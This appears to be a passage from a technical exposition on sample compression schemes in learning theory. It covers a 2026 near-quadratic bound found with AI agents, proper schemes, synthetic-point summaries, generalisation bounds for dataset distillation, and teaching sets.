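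*On the Sample Complexity of Learning Sum-Product Networks* (2019) states the general theorem, due to Ashtiani and colleagues. If τ of m draws and t bits are enough to encode every distribution in a class to within about ε, the class can be learned from m + (τ + t)/ε² draws, up to logarithmic factors. In 2018 Ashtiani and colleagues used the theorem to show that about kn²/ε² draws are enough to learn mixtures of k Gaussians in n dimensions.

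*High-arity Sample Compression* (Coregliano and Opich, 2026) extends compression to concepts with several inputs, such as whether a given person likes a given film. The learner draws m people and m films and sees all m² answers. Answers about the same person are not independent, so the usual proof that compression implies learning does not apply. The paper proves this result with a different inequality, which handles sums of dependent steps. It is still an open question whether learning implies compression in this setting.

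### Where learning and compression stay equivalent

The table shows how large a summary must be for every learnable class to have one. The summaries are exact unless the table lists an allowed error.

| Setting | Size of the summary |
|---|---|
| Finitely many labels, clean or noisy | Bounded |
| Infinitely many labels, finite graph dimension | Bounded |
| Infinitely many labels in general, partial concepts, lists | Must grow with m, roughly like log m |
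| Inputs that an adversary can alter | Must grow with m for some classes |
| Real values, with allowed error ε | Bounded for each ε |
| Real values, best possible fit to noisy data | More than m/2 even for an average under squared error |
| Concepts with several inputs | Unknown |

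## November 2026: a near-quadratic bound and proper compression

In 2022 two papers announced schemes far smaller than the exponential ones of Moran and Yehudayoff, but their authors withdrew both. *Optimally compressing VC classes* (Chase, 2022), which was online for one day in January, announced a scheme of size d for every class of VC dimension d, which would have proved the strongest form of the sample compression conjecture.

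Its proof extends the induction for maximum classes to all classes. When the compressor keeps a point x, it continues with only those concepts that have a twin, another concept that gives x the opposite label and agrees at all the remaining sample points. The reconstructor has only the retained points, so it can check for twins only there and may continue with a larger class. The proof treats the two classes as the same. Suppose a threshold labels the points 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 1 and 0, and the compressor keeps point 2 with label 1. The threshold that labels all three points 1 has no twin, because no threshold labels 2 with 0 and 3 with 1, so the compressor has ruled it out. But the reconstructor has no record that point 3 was in the sample, and nothing in the construction stops it from returning that threshold.

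In December 2022, Mansouri and Zilles announced a proper scheme of size O(d²) in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic*. They withdrew the paper four days later with the comment "Our main claim is wrong", because their construction lacked the link to machine teaching that the size bound relied on.

### The theorem

In November 2026 Cai and colleagues proved that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme with O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) bits of side information. This settles the weaker form of the conjecture, which asks for a size polynomial in d. Doubling d multiplies the new bound by a little more than four, whereas it would roughly square an exponential bound. Whether O(d) is always enough remains open.

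The scheme needs labels for only O(d log d) of the retained examples. The other O(d² log² d) are unlabelled and account for almost all of the scheme's size.

As in the 2015 scheme, the rebuilt rule is a majority vote of concepts from the class, but the votes now have different weights. The theorem limits the size of the summary but not the time it takes to find one.

### Naming the voters with unlabelled points

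Moran and Yehudayoff's compressor stores a separate group of O(d) labelled examples for each voter, while the new scheme describes all the voters together. The new scheme fixes an arbitrary order on the concepts in the class before any sample is given, and the compressor and the reconstructor both use that order.

The compressor then sends a set W of sample points without their labels. These points divide the class into cells, where two concepts share a cell if they agree on every point in W. The first concept in each cell is its representative, and the representatives are the voters. The reconstructor can identify the voters from W alone because it already knows the class and the order.

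For example, let the class consist of the thresholds at 1, 2, …, 10, in that order, and let W contain the points 3 and 7. Thresholds 1 to 3 give both points the label 0, thresholds 4 to 7 give the label 1 only to the point 3, and thresholds 8 to 10 give both points the label 1. The representatives are therefore the thresholds at 1, 4 and 8.

By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, W creates at most (|W| + 1)^d cells, where |W| is the number of points in W, so a few points can identify many voters. With d = 4, ten points can identify up to 386 voters.

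### Recovering the weights

Suppose the compressor has found a set W for which some mix of representatives is accurate, meaning that at every sample point, a representative drawn at random from the mix is wrong with probability at most 1/4. A vote that weights each representative by its probability in the mix gets every sample label right, but the reconstructor doesn't have these weights. The compressor therefore sends a short sequence of labelled examples, from which the reconstructor can compute other weights that also work.

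The method is the multiplicative weights algorithm. All representatives start with equal weight. In each round, the compressor finds the sample point where the wrong label has the largest share of the vote and keeps that point with its correct label. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of every representative that mislabeled the point by a fixed factor below 1. The final vote uses weights averaged over all rounds. The reconstructor repeats the calculation from the retained examples, and needs their labels to determine which representatives were wrong.

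Let N be the number of representatives and n the number of rounds. The standard guarantee for multiplicative weights is that its total error over n rounds exceeds that of any fixed mix by at most √(n ln N/2). The accurate mix has a total error of at most n/4. On average over the rounds, the wrong label's share of the vote at the worst point is therefore at most

1/4 + √(ln N/(2n)).

In each round, the wrong label's share is largest at that round's worst point, so the same bound holds for the averaged weights at every sample point. The bound is below 1/2 when n is greater than 8 ln N. For 386 voters, 48 rounds are enough, however large the sample is. The compressor has to send only 47 labelled examples, because the last round's example would affect only later weights, which are not used.

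Since N is at most (|W| + 1)^d, the number of rounds is O(d log |W|). This is O(d log d) if |W| is polynomial in d.

The unlabelled and labelled points arrive as one set. For each round, the side information gives the position of that round's example in the sorted set, plus one bit indicating whether the example also belongs to W. This takes O(log d) bits per round, for the theorem's total of O(d log² d) bits.

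### Why the dual VC dimension no longer matters

The 2015 proof has to shorten its list of voters because each voter requires O(d) examples. The length of the shortened list depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which can be exponential in d.

Cai and colleagues keep the full list of concepts. Their vote may involve as many as (|W| + 1)^d of them, but this adds little to the compressed size because W specifies them all at once. The proof only counts the ways concepts can label points, and that number depends on the ordinary VC dimension d.

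### What the search for W has to achieve

The compressor still has to find a small W with an accurate mix of representatives. An accurate distribution over the whole class is easy to find, since it can put all its probability on a concept c* that fits the sample. But c* may not be the first concept in its cell, and so may not be the cell's representative. The representative agrees with c* on W but may be wrong everywhere else, so the compressor can't simply move the probability to it.

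We only need a distribution over the whole class such that a concept drawn from it errs with probability at most 1/16 at each sample point and is a representative with probability at least 1/4. If we then drop the other concepts and rescale the remaining probabilities, the error probability at each point grows by a factor of at most four, to at most 1/4.

The search begins with W empty, so that the whole class is one cell, and with all the probability on c*. It runs for at most R rounds, where R is of order d log d. In each round, the compressor allows the error at every sample point to rise by δ = 1/(16R), so the error never exceeds 1/16. It uses this allowance to move probability towards the front of the order within each cell, then adds points to W to split the cells.

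### A game that chooses the next distribution

In the proof, the next distribution comes from a game between two players. Each player picks a distribution that gives every cell the same total probability as the current distribution and keeps the error at each sample point within the new limit. We then pick a cell at random according to these totals, and each player draws a concept from that cell according to their own distribution. The player whose concept comes earlier in the order wins, and a coin flip decides ties.

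The game is the same for both players, so by the minimax theorem there is a distribution that no permitted distribution beats more than half the time. The compressor uses this distribution, called a maximal lottery in voting theory, as the next distribution.

Cai and colleagues give an example with two concepts in one cell. The first in the order, b, is wrong at a single sample point x₀, and the second, c*, is right everywhere. Each player does best by putting as much probability as possible on b, but the error limit at x₀ caps this amount. If the limit is 1%, the maximal lottery puts 1% on b and 99% on c*. Only the limit at x₀ prevents a further shift towards b, and x₀ is also the point that has to be added to W. Adding it puts the two concepts in separate cells, so c* becomes a representative with 99% of the probability and the search ends.

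Another example in the paper shows why an arbitrary accurate distribution is not enough. The class contains the all-0 concept and, for each of a million points, the concept that labels only that point 1. Every point in the sample is labeled 0, and the error limit is again 1%. The uniform distribution over the million single-point concepts is very accurate, since its error at each point is one in a million. But adding 50 points to W would separate only 50 concepts from the rest, and these have just 0.005% of the probability. If the all-0 concept comes last in the order, the maximal lottery instead puts 1% on each of the first 100 single-point concepts, so 50 well-chosen points separate half of the probability from the rest.

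### How the game shows which points to add

In the two-concept example, it was obvious which sample point blocked a further move. In general, many points may block a move together. Linear programming duality assigns each point a weight, which is the rate at which a player's chance of winning would rise if the error limit at that point were relaxed.

The Lagrange multipliers on the error limits sum to at most 1/(2δ). The distribution from the start of the round has error at least δ below the new limit at every point. At worst it never beats the maximal lottery, which beats itself with probability 1/2. Switching from the maximal lottery to that distribution therefore lowers the chance of winning by at most 1/2, so δ times the sum of the multipliers is at most 1/2. If every multiplier is zero, nothing blocks the moves, all the probability is already on representatives, and the search ends.

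Otherwise, we line up the cell's concepts in order along an interval of length 1, giving each a segment whose length is its share of the cell's probability under the maximal lottery. A concept's position is the midpoint of its segment. Suppose that c₁ comes before c₂, their positions are a distance g apart, and c₂ has positive probability. Moving probability from c₂ to c₁ would improve the chance of winning at rate g. Since the maximal lottery is already optimal, the additional errors of c₁, weighted by their prices, must total at least g. Each of these errors occurs at a point where c₁ and c₂ disagree.

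So if we draw a sample point with probability proportional to its price, it separates c₁ from c₂ with probability at least

2δg.

In the two-concept example, x₀ is the only point with a price, so every draw separates b from c*.

### Each round ends the search or raises the entropy

The next step depends on how the probability is spread within the cells. A cell is concentrated if one concept has more than half of its probability.

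Suppose that concentrated cells hold at least half of the total probability. In each of them, the heavy concept has a segment longer than 1/2, so its midpoint is more than 1/4 beyond the position of any earlier concept. A random point drawn by price therefore separates the heavy concept from each earlier one with probability above δ/2. The compressor adds an ε-net, a set of points that includes at least one from every disagreement set of probability at least δ/2. The disagreement sets of pairs of concepts form a class of VC dimension below 10d, so a net of O((d/δ) log(1/δ)) points exists. No earlier concept then shares a cell with the heavy one, which becomes a representative. The representatives now have more than half of the probability in the concentrated cells, and so more than 1/4 of the total, which ends the search.

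Otherwise, more than half of the total probability lies in cells where no concept has more than half of the cell's probability. In each of these cells, more than 1/8 of the cell's probability is at positions up to 3/8, and more than 1/8 is at positions 5/8 and above. A concept from the first group and one from the second are at least 1/4 apart, so one random point separates them with probability at least δ/2. With 2/δ random points, a given pair is separated with probability at least 1 − 1/e, which is more than 1/2.

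To measure progress in this case, the proof uses the Shannon entropy of the cells' total probabilities. The entropy is zero when one cell has all the probability, and it can never exceed log₂ of the number of cells. When W grows, the entropy rises by at least the probability that two concepts drawn independently from the same old cell end up in different new ones. On average over the random points, this is more than

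1/2 · 2 · 1/8 · 1/8 · 1/2 = 1/128.

Some choice of 2/δ points therefore raises the entropy by more than 1/128. The next game doesn't undo this gain, because the players can't change any cell's total probability.

After r such rounds, the entropy is more than r/128. It is also at most d log₂(2r/δ + 1), because W has at most 2r/δ points. The lower bound grows linearly in r and the upper bound only logarithmically, so the search must end within O(d log d) rounds.

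Each round adds 2/δ = 32R points, and there are fewer than R rounds before the last, so these rounds add O(R²) = O(d² log² d) unlabelled points in total. The net, used only at the end, has the same order of size. Using a net in every round would have taken about d³ points. Fewer random points are enough in the earlier rounds because they only have to separate enough pairs to raise the entropy, while a net separates all the necessary pairs at once.

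### The size of the constants

The proof sets R = 4096 · d · L, where L is log₂(d + 2) rounded up. For d = 10, L is 4 and R is 163,840. If the search ran for R rounds, the entropy would exceed 1,280 bits. But W would have at most 32R² points, about 8.6 × 10^11, which limits the entropy to about 396 bits.

The constants can be improved. For d = 10, the same argument works with R = 46,100, which lowers 32R² to about 6.8 × 10^10. The labelled part of the summary is much smaller, with about 3,200 examples under the paper's constants if the final net is small compared with 32R².

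In the earlier calculation for d = 10, with the largest possible dual dimension and a hidden constant of 1, the 2015 scheme kept up to 166 million examples. On the same assumptions, a compressor could keep an entire sample of 800 billion points without exceeding the new bound, which is smaller than the 2015 bound only from about d = 25. Like the 2015 theorem, the new bound matters because it sets one limit for samples of every size. For a real dataset, boosting keeps far fewer examples.

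### How AI agents found the proof

Cogentic, a system of AI agents, found the proof on its own using Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. Seven of the paper's authors had described Cogentic in September 2026. According to the paper's disclosure, they asked it to resolve the sample compression conjecture and gave it no hints about the approach. The prompt set three levels of success: a full resolution, perhaps up to logarithmic factors; a polynomial bound; or any bound below exponential. The run cost about $344 at Gemini's list price.

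The first polynomial bound was about d¹⁶. The system then reduced it to about d⁶ and then d³, ignoring logarithmic factors, and later to d² log³ d and d² log² d. The authors simplified the proof, improved the exposition and worked out how the proof's techniques relate to earlier research. They include Manfred Warmuth, who helped define compression schemes in 1986 and state the conjecture in 1995, and Shay Moran, who co-wrote the 2015 proof.

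Many of the new scheme's components were already familiar. Moran and Yehudayoff had used a vote and the minimax theorem, multiplicative weights came from online learning, and maximal lotteries from voting theory. The scheme combines them so that a few unlabelled points can represent a very large set of voters.

### A proper scheme for every class

In the same month, Chernikov proved that every class of VC dimension d has a proper scheme of size 2^O(d), which answers a question Ben-David and colleagues asked in 2017. In a proper scheme, the rebuilt rule has to belong to the class, so it can't simply be the result of a vote.

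Chernikov's construction narrows the class in steps. Let *a* be a concept that fits the sample, and let *r* be the VC dimension of the remaining concepts on the sample points. If *r* is zero, all the remaining concepts agree on the sample, so the reconstructor can output the first in a fixed order. If *r* is positive, either the reconstructor can already find a remaining concept that fits the sample, or there is a small set of test points such that keeping only the concepts that agree with *a* on them lowers the dimension to at most *r* − 1. The dimension starts at no more than *d*, so at most *d* reductions are needed.

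For example, the class of all sets of at most two points from a domain of ten has VC dimension 2. Suppose the sample contains all ten points and a is {3, 7}. If we keep only the sets that contain 3, each can have at most one other point, so the dimension falls to 1. If we then keep only those that also contain 7, only {3, 7} is left and the dimension is 0.

Now suppose a is the empty set. Requiring the label 0 at a few points doesn't help, because any two of the other points are still shattered. A majority vote among three groups of concepts does work. The first group is the four subsets of {1, 2}, which shatter that pair and differ from the empty set only at 1 and 2. The subsets of {3, 4} and of {5, 6} form the other two groups, and each shatters its own pair and differs from the empty set only there. At every point in the domain, at least two of the three groups agree entirely with the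 empty set, so the majority gives every point the correct label, 0.

The general case is similar. For each set of r sample points that the remaining concepts shatter, Chernikov considers groups of 2^r concepts that together produce every labelling of the set. If a few test points distinguish a from at least one concept in every group, then the remaining concepts that agree with a on those points shatter no set of r sample points. If not, the minimax theorem and a sampling argument give a short list of groups such that, at every test point, all the concepts in more than half of the groups agree with a.

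The reconstructor receives the shattered sets corresponding to these groups and doesn't need to know the concepts in them. For each point y and each label, it counts how many of these sets the remaining concepts with that label at y still shatter. A label wins if it keeps more than half of the sets. The two labels can't both win at a sample point y. If they did, at least one set would be shattered under both labels, and adding y to it would give a shattered set of r + 1 sample points. The winning labels match a on the sample and on all the test points where only one label wins.

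In the example, the winning labels form a concept in the class, but in general they may not. To find a concept that is in the class, Chernikov chooses a list of concepts in advance for each possible result of the vote. Each list is as long as it can be with at most K of its concepts differing from the vote at any point, where K is 2^(d+2) − 3. The compressor finds the first concept on the list that fits the sample. If another concept comes just before it, that concept must differ from the vote at some sample point, and the compressor keeps that point. At most K listed concepts differ from the vote there, and the concept the compressor found either comes right after one of them or is first on the list, so the reconstructor has at most K + 1 candidates. Some concept on the list always fits the sample, because otherwise a theorem about sets with common points would give a test point where the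 vote disagrees with a, and the vote agrees with a at all the test points.

The test points may lie outside the sample, so the compressor can't send them directly. A fixed rule produces each one from a group of O(d² · 2^d) sample points, and the compressor keeps that group instead. The reconstructor doesn't receive a's labels for the test points, so it tries every possible way of narrowing the class, lists the resulting candidates, and uses the side information to pick one. The scheme keeps O(d^5 · 4^d) examples and needs O(d^6 · 4^d) bits.

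Chernikov also used AI, but over several months and with more human direction. Chernikov proved a special case by hand in spring 2026, then used GPT-5.6 to prove another and GPT-6 to extend the result to general classes, assuming that certain related classes also had finite VC dimension. Further work with GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 removed this assumption, and Chernikov then substantially reworked the proof.

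### What remains open

For ordinary schemes, the best known lower bound is linear in d, and the best upper bound is now about d². Nobody knows of a class with two labels that needs more than d labelled examples, so even the strongest version of the conjecture could still be true. In April, Liu and Li (2026) announced a bound of d in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, but it applies to teaching sets for whole concepts, not to the compression of arbitrary samples.

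The labelled part of the new scheme is close to linear, at O(d log d). Proving the conjecture the same way would require specifying a suitable set of voters with only O(d) unlabelled points and removing the remaining logarithms. The best general bound for proper schemes is still exponential, and Chernikov asks whether a polynomial or even linear size is possible.

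## Why the proof fails for a synthetic dataset, and how counting bits repairs it

In every scheme so far, the compressor sends examples from the sample. Suppose it may instead send k labelled points from anywhere in the domain, while the reconstructor must still label the whole sample correctly. With this one change to the definition, k no longer limits how much information the summary contains or how often the resulting rule is wrong on new data.

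### One number can hold a whole sample

Let the domain be all numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and let the class contain every function that labels each of these numbers 0 or 1. The class shatters every finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. Any class with a subset scheme of bounded size is learnable, so this class has no such scheme, but it has a synthetic scheme of size one.

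The trick is to write the whole sample into the digits of a single number. Suppose the sample labels 0.25 with a 1, 0.5 with a 0 and 0.75 with a 1. The compressor writes a 1 for each example and then a 0 to end the count, which gives 1110. Next come the three labels, 101. Then come the first decimal digits of the three points, 257, their second digits, 505, and so on. The result is

0.1110101257505.

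The compressor sends this number as its only synthetic point and can give it either label. The reconstructor counts the 1s before the first 0, reads that many labels, and assigns the remaining digits to the three points in turn. It then has the entire sample, so it can return the rule that gives these points their labels and labels everything else 0. The code works for samples of any size and for points with infinitely many digits, as long as both the compressor and the reconstructor avoid expansions that end in repeating 9s.

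This rule only stores the data. If the target labels every point 1 and the points come from the uniform distribution, the rule is right on the m sample points and wrong everywhere else, so its true error is 100%. If the 1986 theorem applied here with k = 1, it would guarantee with 99% confidence that the error is at most 0.14% after 10,000 examples.

The reconstructor can also be a smooth formula. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows that

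f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

can match any list of values between 0 and 1 at x = 0, 1, 2, … as closely as we like. Only α depends on the data, and τ sets the precision. Boué first explains a simpler version. To store 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 with two binary digits each, we join their digits 11, 01 and 10 into the binary number 0.110110, which is 0.84375. Multiplying by 4 moves the digits two places to the left. If we then drop the whole-number part, the remaining number begins with the digits of the second value.

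Storing a thousand eight-bit values takes an α with about 2,400 decimal digits, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Boué points out that α contains the data without any learning, so there is no reason to expect the formula to predict new values. The example is a reason not to judge a model by its number of parameters, or a synthetic dataset by its number of points.

A related problem shows how much the subset condition restricts a compressor. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which the compressor receives a finite set of numbers and sends some of them to the reconstructor, which must then name a finite set containing all the original numbers. For whole numbers, sending the largest is enough, because the reconstructor can name every number up to it. For numbers between 0 and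 1, sending at most k of them is enough exactly when the interval has fewer than ℵ_k points, where ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on are the successive sizes of infinite sets. The standard axioms of mathematics do not determine whether any such k exists. If the compressor may send any number, including one it did not receive, it can win by sending a single number made with the digit code.

Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, adds that no Borel function can even compress m + 1 points to m in this game. Borel functions include practically anything with an explicit formula. The proof is short if the compressor's choice varies continuously with the points. A small movement of the points then cannot change which one it drops, so it always drops the point in the same position, say the largest. Infinitely many sets that differ only in their largest point then have the same summary,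 and no finite answer contains them all.

### The step that breaks

The 1986 proof adds up failure probabilities over every set of positions the compressor might choose. A synthetic point has no position, and it may depend on all m examples, which leaves none to test the rule. If we fixed the synthetic point in advance, all m examples would be independent tests, and a rule with error above ε would fit them all with probability below (1 − ε)^m. But the compressor picks its point after seeing the sample, so we would have to add up this probability over every value the point could take, and there are infinitely many.

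Five different changes restore a guarantee.

### Counting the bits

A computer stores each point with finite precision, so there are only finitely many possible summaries. If there are N of them, the sum has N terms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error then exceeds the training error by at most

√[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

This is the Occam bound, with the synthetic dataset as the description of the rule. It gives no useful guarantee for the digit code, as it should. The labels alone take m bits, so ln N is at least 0.69m and the bound is at least 0.59, which is worse than guessing.

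Now suppose we want to summarise the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It contains 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, each image takes 24,576 bits.

If the compressor chooses 100 of the real images, ln N is about 718 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The rule is then tested on the other 49,900 images, and the bound for subset summaries limits the gap between training error and true error to 0.085 with 99% confidence. If the compressor may instead create 100 images freely, describing them takes about 2.46 million bits, or 1.70 million nats. The bound is then 4.1, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1. A single free image gives a bound of 0.41, and six raise it above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing even with only one free image per class.

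The real images take far fewer bits than synthetic ones because the pixels come from the sample, so the compressor only has to record which images it chose, at about 10 bits each.

When the bound is above 1, this calculation can't rule out poor generalisation, but the model may still generalise well. For example, if the invented threshold point 5.0 from the first section is stored with unlimited precision, N is infinite and counting bits gives no guarantee. The direct proof for thresholds still shows that the rule is likely to be accurate on new data when the sample is large.

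For 50,000 images, the bound falls below 1 when the whole summary takes fewer than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Distillation as Data Compression*, measure synthetic datasets in bits per class instead of images per class. They store each image as rounded numbers that a very small network turns into a picture, and they count the bits for the numbers, the labels and the network. At comparable accuracy, their datasets are up to 170 times smaller than those from standard distillation.

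If the same factor applied to our 100 images, they would take about 14,500 bits and the bound would be 0.32. Labels can also take many bits. Naming one of ten classes takes less than four bits, but many distillation methods give each image a probability for every class, which takes 320 bits per image if each probability is a 32-bit number.

The short description may even be approximate. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) bounds the true error of a classifier that could be replaced with one from a finite list with hardly any change in its outputs. The bound applies to the original classifier, not just its replacement. It depends on the logarithm of the list's length, divided by m, and on how many training examples the original gets right by a clear margin. A rule that comes from high-precision synthetic images can therefore have a useful guarantee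 if a much coarser rule would give nearly the same outputs.

### Restricting the rules that the reconstructor can return

If the reconstructor always returns a concept from a class of VC dimension d, the ordinary VC bound applies. The bound covers every concept in the class that fits the sample, so it holds regardless of how the compressor found the summary, how many synthetic points it sent or how precise they are.

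Suppose the compressor sends two points in the plane, one labelled 1 and the other 0, and the reconstructor gives every other point the label of the nearer one. The boundary is the line halfway between the two points, so the rule is a half-plane and d is 3. If the rule fits 10,000 examples, Blumer and colleagues' formula limits its true error to about 2.2% with 99% confidence.

For this kind of reconstructor, the number of synthetic points matters. A summary of k points contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the label of a new point depends only on which side it lies of the line halfway between each pair. Each line can divide m sample points in at most (m + 1)³ ways, so for a fixed k the number of possible labellings grows no faster than a power of m. The VC dimension is therefore finite, although the bound gets weaker as k grows. The digit code has no such limit because its reconstructor can produce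 every labelling of every finite sample.

This approach rarely helps with large neural networks. As Grønlund and colleagues note, these networks often have more parameters than training examples and can memorise the training data. A VC bound that covers every function such a network could compute is then too weak to explain why it generalises.

### Making the new points from real ones

The 1986 definition restricts what the compressor sends but not what the reconstructor does with it, so the reconstructor may create new points from the retained examples. In the first section, the compressor kept 4.0 and 6.0, and the reconstructor created a threshold at their midpoint, 5.0. Chernikov's proper scheme gets its test points the same way.

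Virtual support vectors work on the same principle. After training an SVM, we keep its support vectors, the examples that determine the hyperplane. We then add altered copies that should have the same label, such as a handwritten 7 moved by one pixel, and retrain the SVM on the enlarged set. If the reconstructor makes the copies by a fixed procedure, this is still a subset scheme. With 100 retained images, each moved by one pixel in each of four directions, the reconstructor trains on 500 images, 400 of them synthetic. The bound on the gap between training and true error is still 0.085, because the compressor made no further choices.

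Any choice the compressor makes adds to the number of bits it must send. If it picks one of 16 possible alterations for each of the 100 images, it sends another 400 bits, and the bound rises to 0.10. If it instead picks 100 pairs of images and the reconstructor averages each pair, ln N is about 1,731 and the bound is 0.13. The 100 averages may look unlike any real image, but specifying them takes about 2,500 bits instead of 2.46 million. If the compressor then adjusted their pixels freely, it would have to send the adjustments too, and the bound would have to count those bits.

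### Testing on held-out examples

We can also set some examples aside before making the summary and use them only to test the rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error exceeds the error on 10,000 held-out images by at most 1.5 percentage points, with 99% confidence, whatever the summary contains. The 1986 proof works in a similar way, but its compressor already has access to the test examples when it chooses among rules. The term ln N accounts for this.

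The same correction applies if we reuse the held-out images. If we make 1,000 synthetic datasets, test a model trained on each and keep the best, the margin grows from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. This assumes we make all 1,000 datasets before seeing any results. If each result influences the next dataset, the held-out images effectively become training data and the calculation no longer holds.

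A held-out test is simple and often gives the tightest guarantee, but it uses up examples that could have gone into the summary. The guarantee also applies only to the model we tested, so anyone who trains a different network on the same synthetic images needs to test that network too.

### Limiting the influence of each example

The digit code fails because its one point reveals the whole sample. If a summary reveals little about which examples were in the sample, the resulting rule cannot fit those examples much better than new ones. Mutual information between the sample and the summary is one way to measure how much the summary reveals. But when the data are continuous, even one real example contains infinite information, so this measure gives no guarantee for a compressor that keeps a single example.

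Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solve this with a thought experiment. We draw 2m examples, arrange them in m pairs, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training sample. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the amount that the output reveals about the coin tosses to someone who knows all 2m examples. It lies between 0 and m ln 2 nats, or one bit per pair. On average over samples, the gap between training error and true error is at most

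√(2 · CMI / m).

Given the 2m examples, there are at most (2m)^k possible subset summaries of size k, so the CMI of a subset scheme is at most k ln(2m). For a summary of 100 out of 50,000 images, this is 1,151 nats, which limits the average gap to 0.21. That is looser than the earlier 0.085, but CMI also applies to synthetic summaries. When the data are continuous, the digit code reveals every coin toss, so the bound on its average gap is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, which is too large to guarantee anything.

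A compressor can keep the information low by adding random noise. A randomised method is differentially private with parameter η if changing any one example multiplies the probability of each possible set of outputs by at most e^η. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that this keeps the mutual information to at most η²m/2, which makes the average gap at most η. With η = 0.1, the average gap is at most 10 percentage points, even if the compressor sends a million synthetic points of unlimited precision. The same guarantee holds for any model trained on the synthetic points alone. The noise may still make the model inaccurate, since the guarantee only limits the average gap between the training error and the true error.

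We can also measure the influence of an example directly. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Wang and Mao, 2023) starts from an exact formula for the average gap. We replace one example with a new one, repeat the whole procedure, including constructing the synthetic dataset, and record how much the loss on the original example rises. The average rise over all examples and samples equals the average gap. So if replacing an example never changes a loss by more than 0.05, the average gap is at most 0.05. Wang and Mao combine this stability with the information that the output contains about each individual example, which gives tighter bounds than information alone.

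Information bounds can also be vacuous for learners that generalise well. Earlier work constructed such cases in convex optimisation, including some where the number of parameters grows like m⁴ log m. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) obtain a useful bound for these cases. They project the learned parameters onto a random space with far fewer dimensions, round them, and measure the information in the result. Their bound also includes the small change in the generalisation gap caused by projection and rounding, and it shrinks like 1/√m. The learner is unchanged, so the earlier bounds were vacuous because of how they measured information.

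### Where new points do better

A synthetic point can lie where the sample has no point, so a synthetic summary can be much smaller than a subset summary. Suppose a sample has positive examples at (0, 1), (10, 1), (20, 1) and so on, and negative examples at (5, −1), (15, −1), (25, −1) and so on. The reconstructor gives each point the label of the nearest point in the summary. Two synthetic points, (2, 1) with label 1 and (2, −1) with label 0, are enough to label the whole sample correctly, because the boundary between them is the horizontal axis.

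A subset summary for this reconstructor has to keep every example. Suppose it leaves out a positive example p, and the nearest positive example it keeps, q, lies to the right. The reconstructor labels p correctly only if the summary also leaves out every negative example closer to p than q is, including the first one to the right of p. But that negative example is closer to q than to any negative example in the summary, so the reconstructor mislabels it. The same argument works if q lies to the left, or if the labels are swapped.

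The result depends on the nearest-neighbour rule, since half-planes have a subset scheme of size 2 with a different reconstructor. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, describe both selecting points from the sample and generating new ones for nearest-neighbour rules. The Condensed Nearest Neighbour algorithm of 1968 starts with one example and adds others that its current selection mislabels, until no example is mislabelled. On the sample above it would keep every example. Other methods generate new points, which may be physically impossible, but Zubek and Kuncheva don't see this as a problem because the points only have to separate the categories.

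The advantage can be just as large for squared error. No subset scheme of size m/2 or less can always recover the mean of m numbers, but a synthetic dataset containing only the mean can.

*Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* (2025) uses a similar fact about linear regression. If we treat the label as one more coordinate, the average squared error of a linear rule depends on the data only through the average products of pairs of coordinates. With q coordinates in total, q synthetic points can reproduce all these averages exactly.

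For example, take three examples, written as (feature, label): (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). The two synthetic points (3.055, 2.837) and (0, 1.134) can replace them. For a line through the origin with slope w, both datasets have an average squared error of 4.667w² − 8.667w + 4.667, up to rounding. A million examples with one feature would also reduce to two points. Training on the synthetic points gives the same line as training on the full data, so any guarantee for that line still holds, even though the two points have unlimited precision.

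Neural networks don't have such an exact reduction in general, but a few synthetic points can still convey a simple pattern. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) tests a target function of ten variables that depends on only one direction in the input space, and the first stage of training needs just one synthetic point. The error of the network trained on the distilled data fell as the original sample grew from 10 to 100,000 examples and as the method used more random initialisations.

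The number of synthetic points can again appear in an error bound under suitable assumptions about training. *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation* (2025) assumes standard regularity conditions for training and bounds the error of a model trained on k synthetic points. The error can fall as k grows, down to a floor that depends on how closely k points can match the real data. Regularity is a strong assumption for an arbitrary reconstructor. In the digit code, for example, changing one digit of the synthetic point can change the size of the stored sample, and therefore the entire rule.

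## Teaching sets and private synthetic data: points chosen outside the sample

The digit code from the previous section works because the compressor and the reconstructor agree in advance on an encoding unrelated to the concept class. Machine teaching researchers call this collusion, and their definitions rule it out. In their setting, a teacher who knows the target concept picks labelled points from anywhere in the domain, and a learner who knows only the class must infer the concept from them. A teaching set is therefore a synthetic summary that must use the structure of the class.

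### The teaching dimension

A teaching set for a concept is a set of points, labeled by that concept, that no other concept in the class fits. The teaching dimension of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest-to-teach concept.

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) gives an example with four points around a circle. Each of the four concepts labels two neighbouring points 1 and the other two 0. One example is never enough to identify a concept. For instance, if point 1 is positive, the concept could be {1, 2} or {4, 1}. Two well-chosen examples are always enough, so the teaching dimension is 2.

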